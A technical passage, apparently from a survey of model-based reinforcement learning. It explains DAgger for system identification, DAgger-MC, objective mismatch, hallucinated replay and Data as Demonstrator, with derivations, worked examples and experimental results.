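J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

The middle bracket is the *planning error*, ε_plan, which is how much better π′ does than the planner's policy inside the model. Each of the other two brackets is the prediction error for one policy, so the inequality above bounds it. But these bounds depend on the model's error on the states and actions that π̂ and π′ visit, and Batch only makes the error small under ν.

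The *mismatch coefficient* c(π) closes this gap. It is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of D_π(s, a)/ν(s, a). Since an L1 distance is never negative, its average under D_π is at most c(π) times its average under ν, which we can call ε_model. This yields Theorem 3.1:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½·[c(π̂) + c(π′)]·H·ε_model

The mismatch here multiplies the model's error, rather than adding a penalty as in NRPI's bound, because L1 distances in different states can't cancel. If ν mixes the distributions of k policies equally, c is at most k for each of those policies.

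### Why the learned policy's mismatch does the damage

The coefficient c(π′) is unavoidable, since no learner can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there is no data, but we can choose ν with a good π′ in mind. The policy π̂ doesn't exist until after the data has been collected, and the planner tends to make c(π̂) large. Where data is scarce, the model may predict costs that are much too low, and a planner that minimises predicted cost will then choose a policy that goes there.

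Ross and Bagnell give an example with three states, which we can call *safe*, *ledge* and *pit*. In the safe state, the learner can stay or step onto the ledge, and either choice costs 0.1. On the ledge, staying is free, but each time there is a 10% chance of falling into the pit. Going back to the safe state costs 0.1. The pit costs 1 at every decision, forever. (The numbers here are illustrative, and γ is 0.9.)

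Suppose ν comes from a policy that acts at random in the safe state, and on the ledge goes back 99% of the time. Staying on the ledge then makes up only 0.3% of the data. A model that omits the fall but is otherwise perfect has an average L1 error of 0.0006 under ν. The planner makes the following comparison:

| Policy | Cost in the model | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step onto the ledge and stay | 0.1 | 4.36 |
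| Always leave the ledge at once | 1 | 1 |

The planner picks the ledge. The resulting policy spends 47% of its decisions (counted under D_π̂) staying there, so c(π̂) is about 152. For the other policy, c is about 1. The theorem limits the extra cost to

−0.9 + ½ × (152.2 + 1.0) × 90 × 0.000622 ≈ 3.39

where −0.9 is the planning error, which is negative because the ledge looks better inside the model. The true extra cost is 3.36. As visits to the ledge become rarer in the data, the bound and the true value meet, so no better analysis of Batch could remove c(π̂) in general.

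Later work calls this problem *model exploitation*. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, researchers in model-based reinforcement learning have mostly tackled it by estimating how uncertain the model is, so that the learner can rely less on its predictions in unfamiliar situations.

The only general way to limit the mismatch coefficients in Batch is to spread ν evenly over all states and actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, this keeps every coefficient at or below 400, which is a poor constant when H is 90. Spreading ν evenly also requires being able to put the system into any state, which is seldom possible outside a simulator. If ν comes from running an existing policy, Batch can return a policy arbitrarily worse than the existing one.

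### Half from exploration, half from the learner

DAgger for system identification deals with c(π̂) by collecting data wherever the planner sends the policy. It starts with any model in the class and plans with it to get π₁. Round i then has these steps:

1. With probability ½, draw a state-action pair from ν and record the next state. Otherwise, run π_i from the start, stop after each decision with probability 1 − γ, and record the last transition.
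2. Repeat step 1 until there are m transitions, and add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
3. Fit a new model to all the data.
4. Plan with the new model to get π_{i+1}.

After N rounds, the learner returns either the mixture policy or the policy with the lowest real cost. Ross and Bagnell remark that the last policy often works just as well, although that requires a further assumption.

Atkeson and Schaal in 1997, and Abbeel and Ng in 2005, had already used a similar method. They fitted a first model to an expert's demonstrations, then repeatedly collected data with the best policy for the current model and refitted the model. Abbeel and Ng proved that this finds a policy as good as the expert's when the model class contains the true dynamics. The 2012 version adds new exploration data in every round and does not need that assumption.

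The proof starts from the inequality that underlies Theorem 3.1, before any mismatch coefficient enters. For the policy in round i,

J(π_i) − J(π′) ≤ ε_plan,i + (H/2) × [error under D_π_i + error under D_π′]

Here "error" is the average L1 error of the model from which the planner computed π_i. The first error is already measured under D_π_i, which supplies half of the new data. The second is at most c(π′) times the error under ν, which supplies the other half. Since c(π′) is at least 1, because two probability distributions can't have every ratio below 1, we can also multiply the first error by c(π′). The bracket is then at most 2·c(π′) times the model's error on the data from round i.

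Averaging over the rounds bounds the cost of the mixture policy, and so of the best policy in the sequence. But the bound contains the error of the model in round i on data from round i, and that model was trained on rounds 1 to i − 1. A new policy may have reached new states in round i, so a good fit to past data doesn't ensure that this error is small.

Online learning solves the problem as it did for DAgger with an expert, with models in place of policies. If the learner is no-regret, the models' average error on their own rounds is at most the hindsight error plus a regret that goes to zero. Calling these ε_model and ε_regret, we arrive at Theorem 4.1:

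J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′)·H·(ε_model + ε_regret)

The bound no longer contains the coefficient c(π̂). The comparison policy π′ can be any policy, even one that is not optimal for any model in the class. The planning error is now averaged over the N rounds, so an occasional bad plan does limited harm.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose γ = 0.9 and costs lie between 0 and 1, so H = 0.9/0.01 = 90 and no policy's total cost can exceed 10. Suppose also that ν samples each state-action pair at least half as often as the comparison policy visits it, so c = 2. If planning is perfect, the regret has vanished, and the best model has an L1 error of 0.01, the penalty is 2 × 90 × 0.01 = 1.8. That guarantee is useful, but it requires a model that gets 99.5% of the probability right.

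The learner can't compute the L1 distance, though, because it observes single next states, not their probabilities. It can instead minimise the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the real and the predicted probability. This means choosing the model that makes the observed transitions most likely, which for linear models with Gaussian noise amounts to ordinary linear regression. The L1 distance is at most √(2 × KL), so the bound still holds with √(2 × KL) in place of the L1 distance. A KL divergence of 0.01 gives √0.02 ≈ 0.14 and a penalty of about 25, which guarantees nothing because no cost exceeds 10. Getting the penalty back to 1.8 requires a KL divergence of 0.00005.

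A longer effective horizon makes the requirement stricter. For γ = 0.99, H is 9,900 and the highest possible cost is 100, so with c = 2 the L1 error has to be below 0.005 before the bound excludes anything. H grows quadratically in 1/(1 − γ), as cloning's bound does in T, and collecting data from the learned policy doesn't change this. Ross and Bagnell's appendix includes a form of the inequality that can, because it replaces the second factor in H with the actual range of the model's cost-to-go. For γ = 0.9, if no state is more than 1 worse than any other, instead of 10, then 90 becomes 9 and the penalty falls from 1.8 to 0.18. This range plays a similar role to the recoverability constant u.

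For continuous states, the L1 distance has the same weakness as the 0–1 loss for joystick positions. A deterministic model that predicts a position one millimetre off has an L1 distance of 2 from a deterministic system. Noise can reduce this distance. If the model and the system both have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the L1 distance is at most about 0.8/σ times the distance between their means. With σ = 10 cm, an error of 1 cm gives an L1 distance of up to 0.08 and a penalty of 14.4 in the example above, which still makes the bound useless. An error of 1 mm gives a penalty of 1.44.

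When the model predicts a single next state from a finite set, the L1 distance is twice the probability that the prediction is wrong. The learner can then train a classifier on any loss that is at least as large as the 0–1 loss.

### A good policy, or a class that is too weak

Ross and Bagnell conclude from Theorem 4.1 that DAgger either finds a good policy or reveals that the model class is too weak. This does not hold for Batch, whose model can have a low training error while its policy is bad.

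Suppose the model class in the ledge example contains only deterministic models. The best of them still predicts that the learner stays on the ledge, because that happens nine times out of ten. DAgger therefore returns the same bad policy as Batch, with a real cost of 4.36. But a quarter of DAgger's data consists of attempts to stay on the ledge, so the model mispredicts about 2.4% of all transitions, compared with 0.03% under Batch. The L1 error rises from 0.0006 to 0.048, and the theorem's limit on the extra cost is 3.42. The guarantee is weak because no model in the class predicts the ledge accurately, and the higher error on DAgger's data shows this.

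If the class also contains models that predict probabilities, DAgger can find the better policy. It observes a fall about once in 42 transitions, while Batch observes one about once in 3,200. Once the model's predicted chance of a fall exceeds roughly 1.2%, the planner avoids the ledge.

In this either/or result, a poor policy implies a weak model class only if the planning error and the regret are small, and a good policy means one that is good compared with policies that ν covers. The hindsight error also includes states that only the early, bad policies visited, as it did for DAgger with an expert, so a class can have a large error even if it contains an excellent model of everything a good policy would encounter. The learner can't always tell how large the error is. The KL divergence is the model's prediction loss minus the loss of the true dynamics, which depends on how random the environment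 is. The learner can minimise the divergence without knowing the true dynamics' loss, but can't judge whether the result is small without it, because a large prediction loss may come from a weak class or a noisy environment.

The even split between the two kinds of data matters to the guarantee. If exploration data makes up only a small fraction of the dataset, the fitting procedure can choose a model that is inaccurate on that data but has lower error on the learned policies' states. The learner may then settle on a mediocre policy because its model is wrong about the states a better policy would visit. If a share p of the data comes from ν, the factor c·H becomes H/2 times the larger of 1/(1 − p) and c/p. This equals c·H for p = ½ and is 50 times as large for p = 1%. In the methods of Atkeson and Schaal and of Abbeel and Ng, exploration data came only from the first round, so its share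 fell towards zero as the rounds went on.

### How much data

With finite data, the guarantee has an additional term of order √(log(1/δ)/(Nm)), which follows from the same martingale argument as in DAgger's analysis. Ross and Bagnell work out two cases in full, each with one transition per round.

In the first case, the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, and the model is a table of observed frequencies. The model class then contains the true dynamics, so ε_model is zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs |S|²|A|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) transitions to come within c·ε of the comparison policy, apart from the planning error. Ross and Bagnell present this as an improvement on R-max, an earlier algorithm that seeks out unexplored states itself and needs |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) transitions. They also present it as an improvement on a variant of R-max that needs |S||A|/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶),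 but this holds only if |S| is below 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 states for γ = 0.9. Neither R-max nor its variant needs ν.

In the other case, which fits the paper's purpose better, the models are classifiers (support vector machines) whose complexity is limited by a number K, and the class needn't contain the true dynamics. The number of transitions needed is of order K²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), regardless of the number of states. The main advantage of an agnostic guarantee is that a simple model class can be learned from a manageable number of transitions even in an enormous environment, though a penalty proportional to the class's error remains however much data is collected.

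Later work on identification and control often returns to stronger assumptions to get sharper bounds. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification* (2024) also expresses a controller's excess cost in terms of the error in identifying the system, and it derives finite-sample bounds for smooth nonlinear dynamics. But its learner estimates an unknown parameter of the dynamics, so the paper doesn't address the case where no model is right.

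### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger in a helicopter simulator from Abbeel and Ng's work, with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In the hover task, the helicopter had to stay in place despite random forces and torques. One version added the one-step control delay that no model in the class can represent. In the other task, the *nose-in funnel*, the helicopter flew four circles around a vertical axis with its nose pointing at the axis.

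| Task | Control delay | Transitions per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | none | 100 | 50 |
| Hover | one step | 100 | 100 |
| Nose-in funnel | none | 500 | 100 |

For hover, the learner started with a crude linear model and learned corrections to its two matrices. For the funnel, it learned separate corrections for each time step. The planner could solve the resulting linear problems efficiently. The comparison included Batch, the method of Abbeel and Ng, and an expert controller computed by linearising the true dynamics around the desired flight path. Each result is an average over 20 repetitions, with the same 20 random seeds for every method.

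DAgger and Batch each ran with three versions of ν: small random disturbances around the desired path, the expert's flights, and the expert's flights with noise in the controls. DAgger did much better than Batch with every ν on every task. It eventually performed well with all three, while in each hover test Batch performed well with only one. This fits the theory, in which c(π̂) appears in the guarantee for Batch but not in the one for DAgger.

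Abbeel and Ng's method improved on its first policy in hovering but then stopped improving, and it gained only a little on the funnel. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round, which is consistent with the factor c/p. They also tried a method that adjusts the controller directly, without a model. With 100 transitions per round it barely improved, and with 500 its average total cost was still about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

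In the hovering task, DAgger ended up better than the expert. The expert's linear model was accurate only near the hover point, and the noise and the delay, which the expert didn't know about, kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter visited, so its model, though also wrong, was more accurate in those states.

The theorem doesn't predict this last result. When actions are continuous, c(π′) is finite only if ν could have produced the actions of π′. An expert that flies without noise chooses exactly one action in each state, so if its flights supply ν, any controller that chooses differently has an infinite mismatch coefficient. The expert has c = 1, so the theorem guarantees only a policy nearly as good as the expert. The experiments are good evidence for collecting data from the current policy while continuing to explore.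 They don't show how close the bound is to the truth on a problem of this size, because the L1 errors and mismatch coefficients weren't measured.

### What the theorem demands in practice

Like NRPI's guarantee, this one assumes that someone supplies ν, and every source Ross and Bagnell suggest for it requires someone to know roughly which states good policies visit. If the best policy passes through states that ν never samples, its mismatch coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound relative to it. DAgger may still find such a policy, but nothing directs it to search for one. Sampling from the first of the helicopter's three distributions also required placing the helicopter in disturbed states along a path, which is easy in a simulator but very hard in the air.

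The learner also has to return to the start state repeatedly and run whatever policy the planner produces. As written, the algorithm keeps one transition from each run of its own policy. With γ = 0.99 and the simulator's step of 0.05 seconds, a run lasts five seconds on average, so collecting 5,000 transitions would take about seven hours of flying. Some runs will go badly, because the algorithm finds out that the model is wrong on the ledge by sending the learner there. In the hover experiment, Ross and Bagnell ended a training run when the helicopter strayed too far, because someone would have to recover it. A real helicopter would need a pilot ready to take over.

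The planner has to solve a new problem in every round. It can do this exactly and quickly for linear dynamics with quadratic costs, but for nonlinear dynamics the usual methods find only local optima. Ross and Bagnell point out that the model often changes little between rounds, so a few steps of improvement from the previous solution may be enough. The planner also only has to do about as well as π′ inside the model, rather than find the best policy. Even that is hard when the model is complicated and the planner can sample only a limited number of rollouts. Talvitie showed in 2015 that DAgger may perform poorly when the planner is suboptimal.

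## Why can an accurate model still plan badly?

A weak planner can make DAgger for system identification fail even if the model is exact on all the data that DAgger collects, because such a planner also uses the model's predictions about other states. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, this failure counts as planning error.

### Planning by random play

Talvitie studied a simple planner called *one-ply Monte Carlo*, which grew out of an algorithm that Tesauro and Galperin published in 1996. To choose an action in state s, it does the following:

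1. For each available action a, start a rollout in the model at s and take a.
2. Continue the rollout with a fixed *rollout policy* ρ to depth T, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Repeat this many times and average the sums, which gives an estimate Q̄(s, a).
4. Take the action with the highest average in the real environment, and plan again from the next state.

The usual rollout policy picks every action uniformly at random. In the 2017 experiments, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of depth 15 at every step.

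One-ply Monte Carlo evaluates each action by simulating random continuations, so it needs accurate predictions even for moves that no sensible policy would make. An optimal planner only needs accurate predictions for the best continuation of each action. Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. Corridor B leads to a prize of 6. Corridor A leads to two doors, with a prize of 10 behind the green door and 4 behind the red one. The agent knows what the prizes are worth but must learn where the doors lead. With an exact model and no discounting, the rollouts value corridor A at 7, so the agent takes it. At the doors it plans again, picks the green one and gets 10.

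Suppose the first model wrongly predicts that the red door leads to an empty room. The rollouts value corridor A at 5, so the planner takes corridor B. DAgger draws half of its data from ν, generated here by an expert that always takes corridor A and the green door, and half from the current policy, which takes corridor B. Neither opens the red door, so the agent gets 6 instead of 10 in every round, although its model has no error on the data. An optimal planner would get 10 with the same wrong model, because it would choose the green door. Theorem 4.1 still holds, but only because the planning error is 4.

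### How DAgger-MC changes the data

Talvitie's remedy, DAgger-MC, collects data in the way the planner uses the model. According to Talvitie's 2017 paper, each training run has two steps:

1. Choose a first state and action. Half of the time, they come from running the current policy, and a quarter of the time they come from ν. In the remaining quarter, the state is either a start state or one that follows a state-action pair from ν, and the action is the one the current policy would choose there.
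2. Take that action in the real environment, then follow ρ for as many steps as the planner's rollouts need. Record every transition.

After a batch of runs (500 in the 2017 experiments), a no-regret learner updates the model and the planner uses the new one.

In the corridor example, about one run in 16 now starts down corridor A with a state-action pair from ν and then opens the red door at random. The model learns what is behind the door, the estimate for corridor A rises to 7, and the agent gets the reward of 10.

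However, the agent must act randomly in the real environment, starting from states that good policies reach. This is harmless in a video game but would be dangerous with the helicopter from the previous section.

### What the planner itself costs

Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper, which Talvitie adapted from the 2015 result, separates the model's share of the loss from the planner's. Write V^π(s) for the expected discounted reward from state s under policy π, so higher is better. If π̂ is the planner's policy and π is any other policy, then

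E[ V^π(s) − V^π̂(s) ] ≤ 4/(1 − γ) × ε_val + ε_mc

where s is a random start state. The *value error* ε_val is the average difference between the real and the predicted reward from taking an action and then following ρ to depth T. The average covers three groups of state-action pairs:

- the pairs that π̂ visits, with weight ½
- the pairs that π visits, with weight ¼
- the states that π visits, paired with the action π̂ would take there, with weight ¼

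The last two groups reflect the planner's comparison between its own action and π's. If the planner prefers its own, the loss in ρ's value is at most the sum of the errors in its estimates for the two actions. DAgger-MC draws its first states and actions in the same proportions, with ν in place of π.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound multiplies the average value error by 40, and no policy's return can exceed 10. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the average value error is below 0.25, and the value estimates can be as large as 7.9 at depth 15.

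The *planner error* ε_mc would remain even with a perfect model. In the published version of the lemma, it has three parts:

- 4/(1 − γ) times the largest error from averaging a limited number of rollouts
- 4/(1 − γ) times the largest error from stopping at depth T
- 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gain, in any state, from choosing the best action once and then following ρ, compared with following ρ all along

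More rollouts reduce the sampling error, and deeper ones reduce the error from stopping early. The last part of the error comes from the weakness of the rollout policy, and more data doesn't reduce it. If the prize behind the red door is 0 instead of 4, the planner values corridor A at 5 even with an exact model, so it takes corridor B and gets 6 instead of 10.

This last part also depends on the worst state. With γ = 0.9, a single state where one well-chosen action gains 0.5 adds 10 to the bound, which makes the bound useless. Such a state will nearly always exist under random play, so Lemma 1 is more useful for deciding what data to collect than for predicting how well the agent will do.

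Planner error is also a practical problem for much stronger planners. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states with ten actions, where one action moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A planner that tries 1,000 random action sequences in a perfect model finds a successful one with probability 0.63 if it looks three steps ahead, but one in ten million if it looks ten steps ahead. One-ply Monte Carlo would do no better, because even after the right first action, a random rollout completes a ten-step chain once in a billion tries.

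In experiments on simulated robots, an identical planner was used with two learning methods, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, whose models were about equally accurate. On one standard set of tasks, planning helped TD-MPC2 on almost every task and hurt MR.Q on all of them. These planners score the end of each rollout with a learned estimate of future reward, so Lemma 1 doesn't cover them. The harm was traced to that estimate being too high for the actions the planner prefers. The main remedy proposed is to train ten such estimates and use the lowest.

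### The Shooter game

In the corridor example, more data could correct the model, but Talvitie's test game, *Shooter*, also has a version in which the model class can't represent the environment. The agent moves a spaceship left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets upwards. It loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for hitting one of the three targets. It earns another 10 if the bullet hits in the same column as the target's bullseye, a white dot.

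In the 2015 version, the bullseyes stood still, so the class contained a perfect model. DAgger still did poorly while DAgger-MC did well, so the planner was the cause. In 2017 Talvitie made the bullseyes move back and forth across their targets. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the 7 × 7 patch around it in the current one. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the current image doesn't show which way it is moving, so no model in the class can predict where it goes next, though the class can predict everything else perfectly.

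This flaw ruins the rollouts of the model with the lowest one-step error, even though the agent can earn 10 per hit without aiming at the bullseye. When a bullseye is in the middle, that model can do no better than give each side a probability of one half. It draws each pixel independently, so the target ends up with two bullseyes a quarter of the time and with none another quarter of the time. The real game never produces such images, so the training data don't show what follows them. The model's next prediction is then little better than a guess, and the image after that is even less like the real game.

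Within a few steps of a rollout, the model gives a low probability to any target still being there. Firing reduces the reward by 1, and a bullet needs time to reach the targets, so simulated shots rarely hit anything and the planner has almost no reason to fire.

The same class contains models that plan well. They make the same errors as this one from real images, but they still make reasonable predictions from impossible images, so the targets don't disappear. Both kinds of model have the same one-step error, because it only measures predictions from real images.

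### One-step and multi-step error

Talvitie's next two lemmas bound the value error ε_val in terms of the model's prediction errors. M is the largest possible reward. Lemma 2, which Talvitie adapted from Ross and Bagnell, uses one-step error:

ε_val ≤ M/(1 − γ) × Σ (γ^t − γ^T) × (average L1 error in predicting the next state from the real state at step t), summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

Lemma 3 uses *multi-step error*, which compares where the rollout is with where the real run is:

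ε_val ≤ M × Σ γ^(t−1) × (average L1 distance between the real and the predicted distribution at step t), summed over t = 1, …, T

The weight in Lemma 2, (γ^t − γ^T)/(1 − γ), equals γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … + γ^(T−1), the discounted number of steps left in the rollout. Lemma 2 therefore counts one wrong prediction as an error at every remaining step, while Lemma 3 counts an error only at the steps where the predicted state is still wrong.

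Suppose γ = 0.9, T = 15 and M = 1, and a model always gets the first step wrong but is exact on every later real state. Lemma 2 gives a bound of 13.9. Lemma 3 also gives 13.9 if the rollout never returns to the right state, but only 1.8 if it returns after one step.

The looseness of Lemma 2 does little harm when the class contains a perfect model, because the one-step error can shrink to zero, and the bound shrinks with it. In a limited class, the error cannot fall below some positive minimum. Suppose that a bullseye in Shooter is in the middle of its target at every second step. Any model in the class then has an L1 error of at least 1 at half of the steps, and Lemma 2 allows a value error of about 20, although no value can exceed 7.9. This holds whether the model's targets vanish or survive.

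Multi-step error is the better measure, but it is hard to minimise directly. For one-step error, every recorded transition is a separate training example with its own label. A prediction 15 steps ahead applies the model 15 times, so each parameter affects the result 15 times. Even for a model that multiplies a number x by w, the squared one-step error is a parabola in w, while the squared 15-step error is a polynomial of degree 30. The steps in between also have no labels, because the data don't include what should follow a state that the model generated.

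Lemma 3 also has a weakness, because it counts an image with one misplaced bullseye as just as wrong as an image with no targets. Talvitie (2018) points out in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* that a wrong state need not matter much if the model still predicts a reasonable reward there.

### Evidence of objective mismatch

Sorg and colleagues in 2010 and Joseph and colleagues in 2013 observed that the most accurate one-step model isn't always the best one for planning. Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020, because training minimises the model's prediction error when the goal is good control.

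The cleanest demonstration comes from Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*. In a small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as the position of a wandering object, have no effect on the task. The researchers took the true dynamics and added noise to chosen parts of the predictions:

| Model | Total prediction error | Success rate |
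|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamics | 0.020 | 97% |
| Noise only on the irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 37% |

Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. The planner uses only the relevant numbers, so the experiment shows how large this gap can be, not how large it usually is. Relevance also depends on the task. When the researchers made a previously irrelevant colour determine which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. Outside such experiments, the learner isn't given a list of relevant numbers, and estimating relevance from a learned model did not work well.

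*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) studies a neural network that predicts a compressed code of the next camera image. On a block-pushing task, one extra pass through the training data cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the error by another 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Over the 15 models saved after the first pass, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On a navigation task, the error fell by 93%, but success also fell, by 0.7 percentage points.

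Noise could hide a modest relationship behind the near-zero correlation, because the 15 models differ little in accuracy and the researchers say that a single evaluation can't resolve differences below about four to seven points. The navigation result is harder to dismiss. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found on the same navigation task that more accurate models did better when the goal was near. When it was far, the two most accurate of three models ended up further from it than an agent that moved at random. We would expect this if errors compound over a rollout, but the result rests on three models and a single random seed.

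Low multi-step error on recorded data doesn't guarantee good planning either. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a model on 872 human-piloted landings in the game LunarLander and used it to plan 25 steps ahead. In one training run, the average return peaked at 153 and then collapsed, while the validation loss and the multi-step prediction error kept improving. Runs with another random seed improved steadily. They screened 108 statistics computed from the models and the recorded data, and none reliably predicted a collapse.

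One possible reason is that, as with Batch, a fixed dataset may not contain the states that the planner's own policy visits. DAgger-MC would collect data from those states, but the study didn't test this.

One response to objective mismatch is *value-aware* model learning, which weights each prediction error by its effect on the estimated values. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper that discusses this approach, also claims that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning. The corridor example and the chain show that this is true only if the planner is good enough.

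Sorg et al. and Joseph et al. went further and tuned the model's parameters directly for control performance. Talvitie objected that this arguably gives up some of the benefits of learning a model. One such benefit is being able to reuse the model for other tasks. The reversed rankings in the grid world illustrate how this can be lost, since a model tuned for one task may be wrong about what the next task requires.

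## What does training a model to correct its own errors guarantee?

In the game Shooter, models with the same one-step error can plan very differently because they respond differently to impossible images. Ordinary training data contains no such images, so in 2014 Talvitie added them. In *hallucinated replay*, the learner trains the model to predict the real next state from a state the model generated. Suppose the model's sample has lost a target that is still in the real game. The new training example pairs that sample with the next real image, which has the target, so the model learns to put the target back.

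### Mini-Golf

Talvitie tested the idea on *Mini-Golf*, a game with black-and-white images of 20 by 3 pixels. The agent only chooses when to hit a ball. The ball rolls right, knocks down a wall, bounces back to the left edge and rolls right again, towards a pit with a sliding cover. The agent earns 1 if the cover is in place when the ball arrives, and nothing otherwise. Because the reward comes so late, the one-ply Monte Carlo planner used rollouts of up to 80 steps.

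The model predicts each pixel from a window around it in the last two images, along with the last two actions. A window of 9 × 3 pixels is enough for perfect predictions. A 7 × 3 window around a pixel next to the ball doesn't show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, so the model sometimes turns that pixel black by mistake. Real images never contain a lone black pixel, so the errors compound as they do in Shooter, and the image soon becomes noise.

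In Talvitie's 30 trials with the 7 × 3 window, planning with models trained only on real inputs did no better than acting at random, while planning with models trained with hallucinated replay was almost perfect. The models trained with hallucinated replay did not predict real images any better, and one version predicted them much worse. They still produced the stray black pixel, but they had learned that lone black pixels turn white.

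That experiment compared three ways of generating the inputs. One replaced the latest image with a sample, another replaced either of the last two images, and the third replaced recent images with a rollout of random length. Replacing either of the last two worked best, which was surprising because the third method produces inputs most like those in a real rollout. Talvitie suggests that samples from deep in a rollout may be too noisy early in training.

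Hallucinated replay can also change which information a model uses. In a variant of Mini-Golf, a digit on the screen showed the reward at the end of each episode. A model trained on real images learned to read the reward from this digit, which works perfectly in the real game. But the 7 × 3 or 9 × 3 windows were too small for the model to predict the digit, so the digit changed erratically during rollouts and so did the predicted reward. With hallucinated replay, the model learned to rely on the ball's position instead, and planning worked.

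Hallucinated replay helped most when the model could represent some of the game but not all of it. With the 9 × 3 window, where a perfect model was available, it learned more slowly than ordinary training before catching up. Neural networks with two hidden units were too weak to support good planning under any training. With five hidden units, ordinary training levelled off early, while hallucinated replay learned more slowly but eventually performed better.

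### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, used almost the same recipe for forecasting and gave it a guarantee. Their algorithm, Data as Demonstrator, needs only recorded runs of a system:

1. Fit a model to the recorded pairs of successive states.
2. Start the model at the first state of each recorded run, and let it predict the whole run from its own outputs.
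3. Pair the model's prediction for step t with the recorded state at step t + 1.
4. Add these pairs to the data, refit the model and return to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the model with the lowest error on validation runs.

Training a model to correct its own errors is DAgger with the model's prediction as the action and the recorded next state as the expert's action. DAgger's theorem therefore applies. With a no-regret learner, some model in the sequence has a loss, measured on the states it generates itself, of at most ε_N plus a term that vanishes as N grows.

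Ordinary one-step training has a much weaker guarantee. If the model is off by at most ε at each real state and magnifies differences between inputs by a factor of up to L, then its error after T further steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^T). For ε = 0.01, L = 1.05 and T = 100, this bound is about 27.

Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, tested the method on recordings of a slot car. On one recording, the standard method produced a linear model with largest eigenvalue 1.0122, so errors in one direction grow 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, and the prediction error 300 steps ahead fell from 0.54 to 0.03, on a scale where the whole track has length 1. On another recording the standard model was already stable, and the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079.

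The theorem concerns prediction, since the forecaster makes no decisions, and its guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that the generated pairs may conflict with one another, in which case no model fits them well. Talvitie's analysis of planning shows that whether this happens depends on the system.

### Lemma 4 and the coin

In the 2017 paper, Talvitie bounded the planner's value error ε_val in terms of hallucinated error. Start the environment and the model in the same state with the same action, then let each follow the policy separately. Lemma 4 states that

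ε_val ≤ M × Σ γ^t × (average L1 distance between the environment's next-state distribution from its state and the model's from its own state at step t), summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The proof starts from multi-step error, the distance between the real and predicted state distributions at step t + 1. Each distribution is an average of next-state distributions over the possible states at step t. We can pair every possible real state with every possible model state and weight each pair by its probability. The distance between the two averages is then at most the weighted average distance between the paired next-state distributions.

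That last step makes the bound loose when differences cancel. In Proposition 5, Talvitie gives an example with a fair coin, which lands on heads or tails from the starting state and then stays that way forever. Even a perfect model flips separately from the environment, so the two disagree half of the time. When the environment has heads and the model has tails, their next-state distributions differ by the largest possible L1 distance, 2. The opposite pairing occurs just as often, so the differences cancel exactly and the multi-step error is zero. Lemma 4 instead adds the sizes of the two differences, which gives a positive bound.

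With γ = 0.9, T = 15 and M = 1, the lemma's bound on this perfect model's value error is about 6.0, while no value can exceed 7.9.

Training on such pairs can harm the model. Suppose half of the training runs start before the flip and half start with a coin that has already landed. When the model's input at the second step is heads, the real coin shows heads three times out of four. A learner that minimises the logarithmic loss will therefore predict a 25% chance that a landed coin turns over at that step. Data as Demonstrator has the same problem, because a recording of one flip can't show what should follow a rollout in which the coin landed the other way.

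Deterministic dynamics alone don't solve the problem. In Proposition 6, the agent has one button that sets the coin to heads and one that sets it to tails. Its policy picks a side at random and then keeps the coin there. The coins in the environment and the model can again end up on different sides, because the policy picks separately in each.

The remedy is to draw one sequence of actions and carry it out in both the real environment and the model. This requires a *blind* rollout policy, whose choices may depend on its earlier actions but not on the state. A policy that acts uniformly at random is blind, and so is one that follows a fixed sequence of actions. Talvitie notes that Oh and colleagues, who modelled Atari games in 2015, chose each action based on the real state and applied it in both. The two runs then share the same actions, but this may not train the model on the state-action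 pairs that the policy would reach inside the model.

Talvitie defends the assumption of determinism by pointing out that much apparent randomness is complexity that the model can't capture. Atari games are fully deterministic, for example, though players often think otherwise. But the coin problem can still arise in a deterministic game. Suppose a coin lies under a cup from the start, and the model's input is only the screen. When the cup lifts, the best available prediction is heads or tails with equal probability, so half of the hallucinated pairs will match heads with tails. The theory remains valid because the model class contains no perfect model to penalise, but hallucinated training still teaches the model that coins turn over by themselves.

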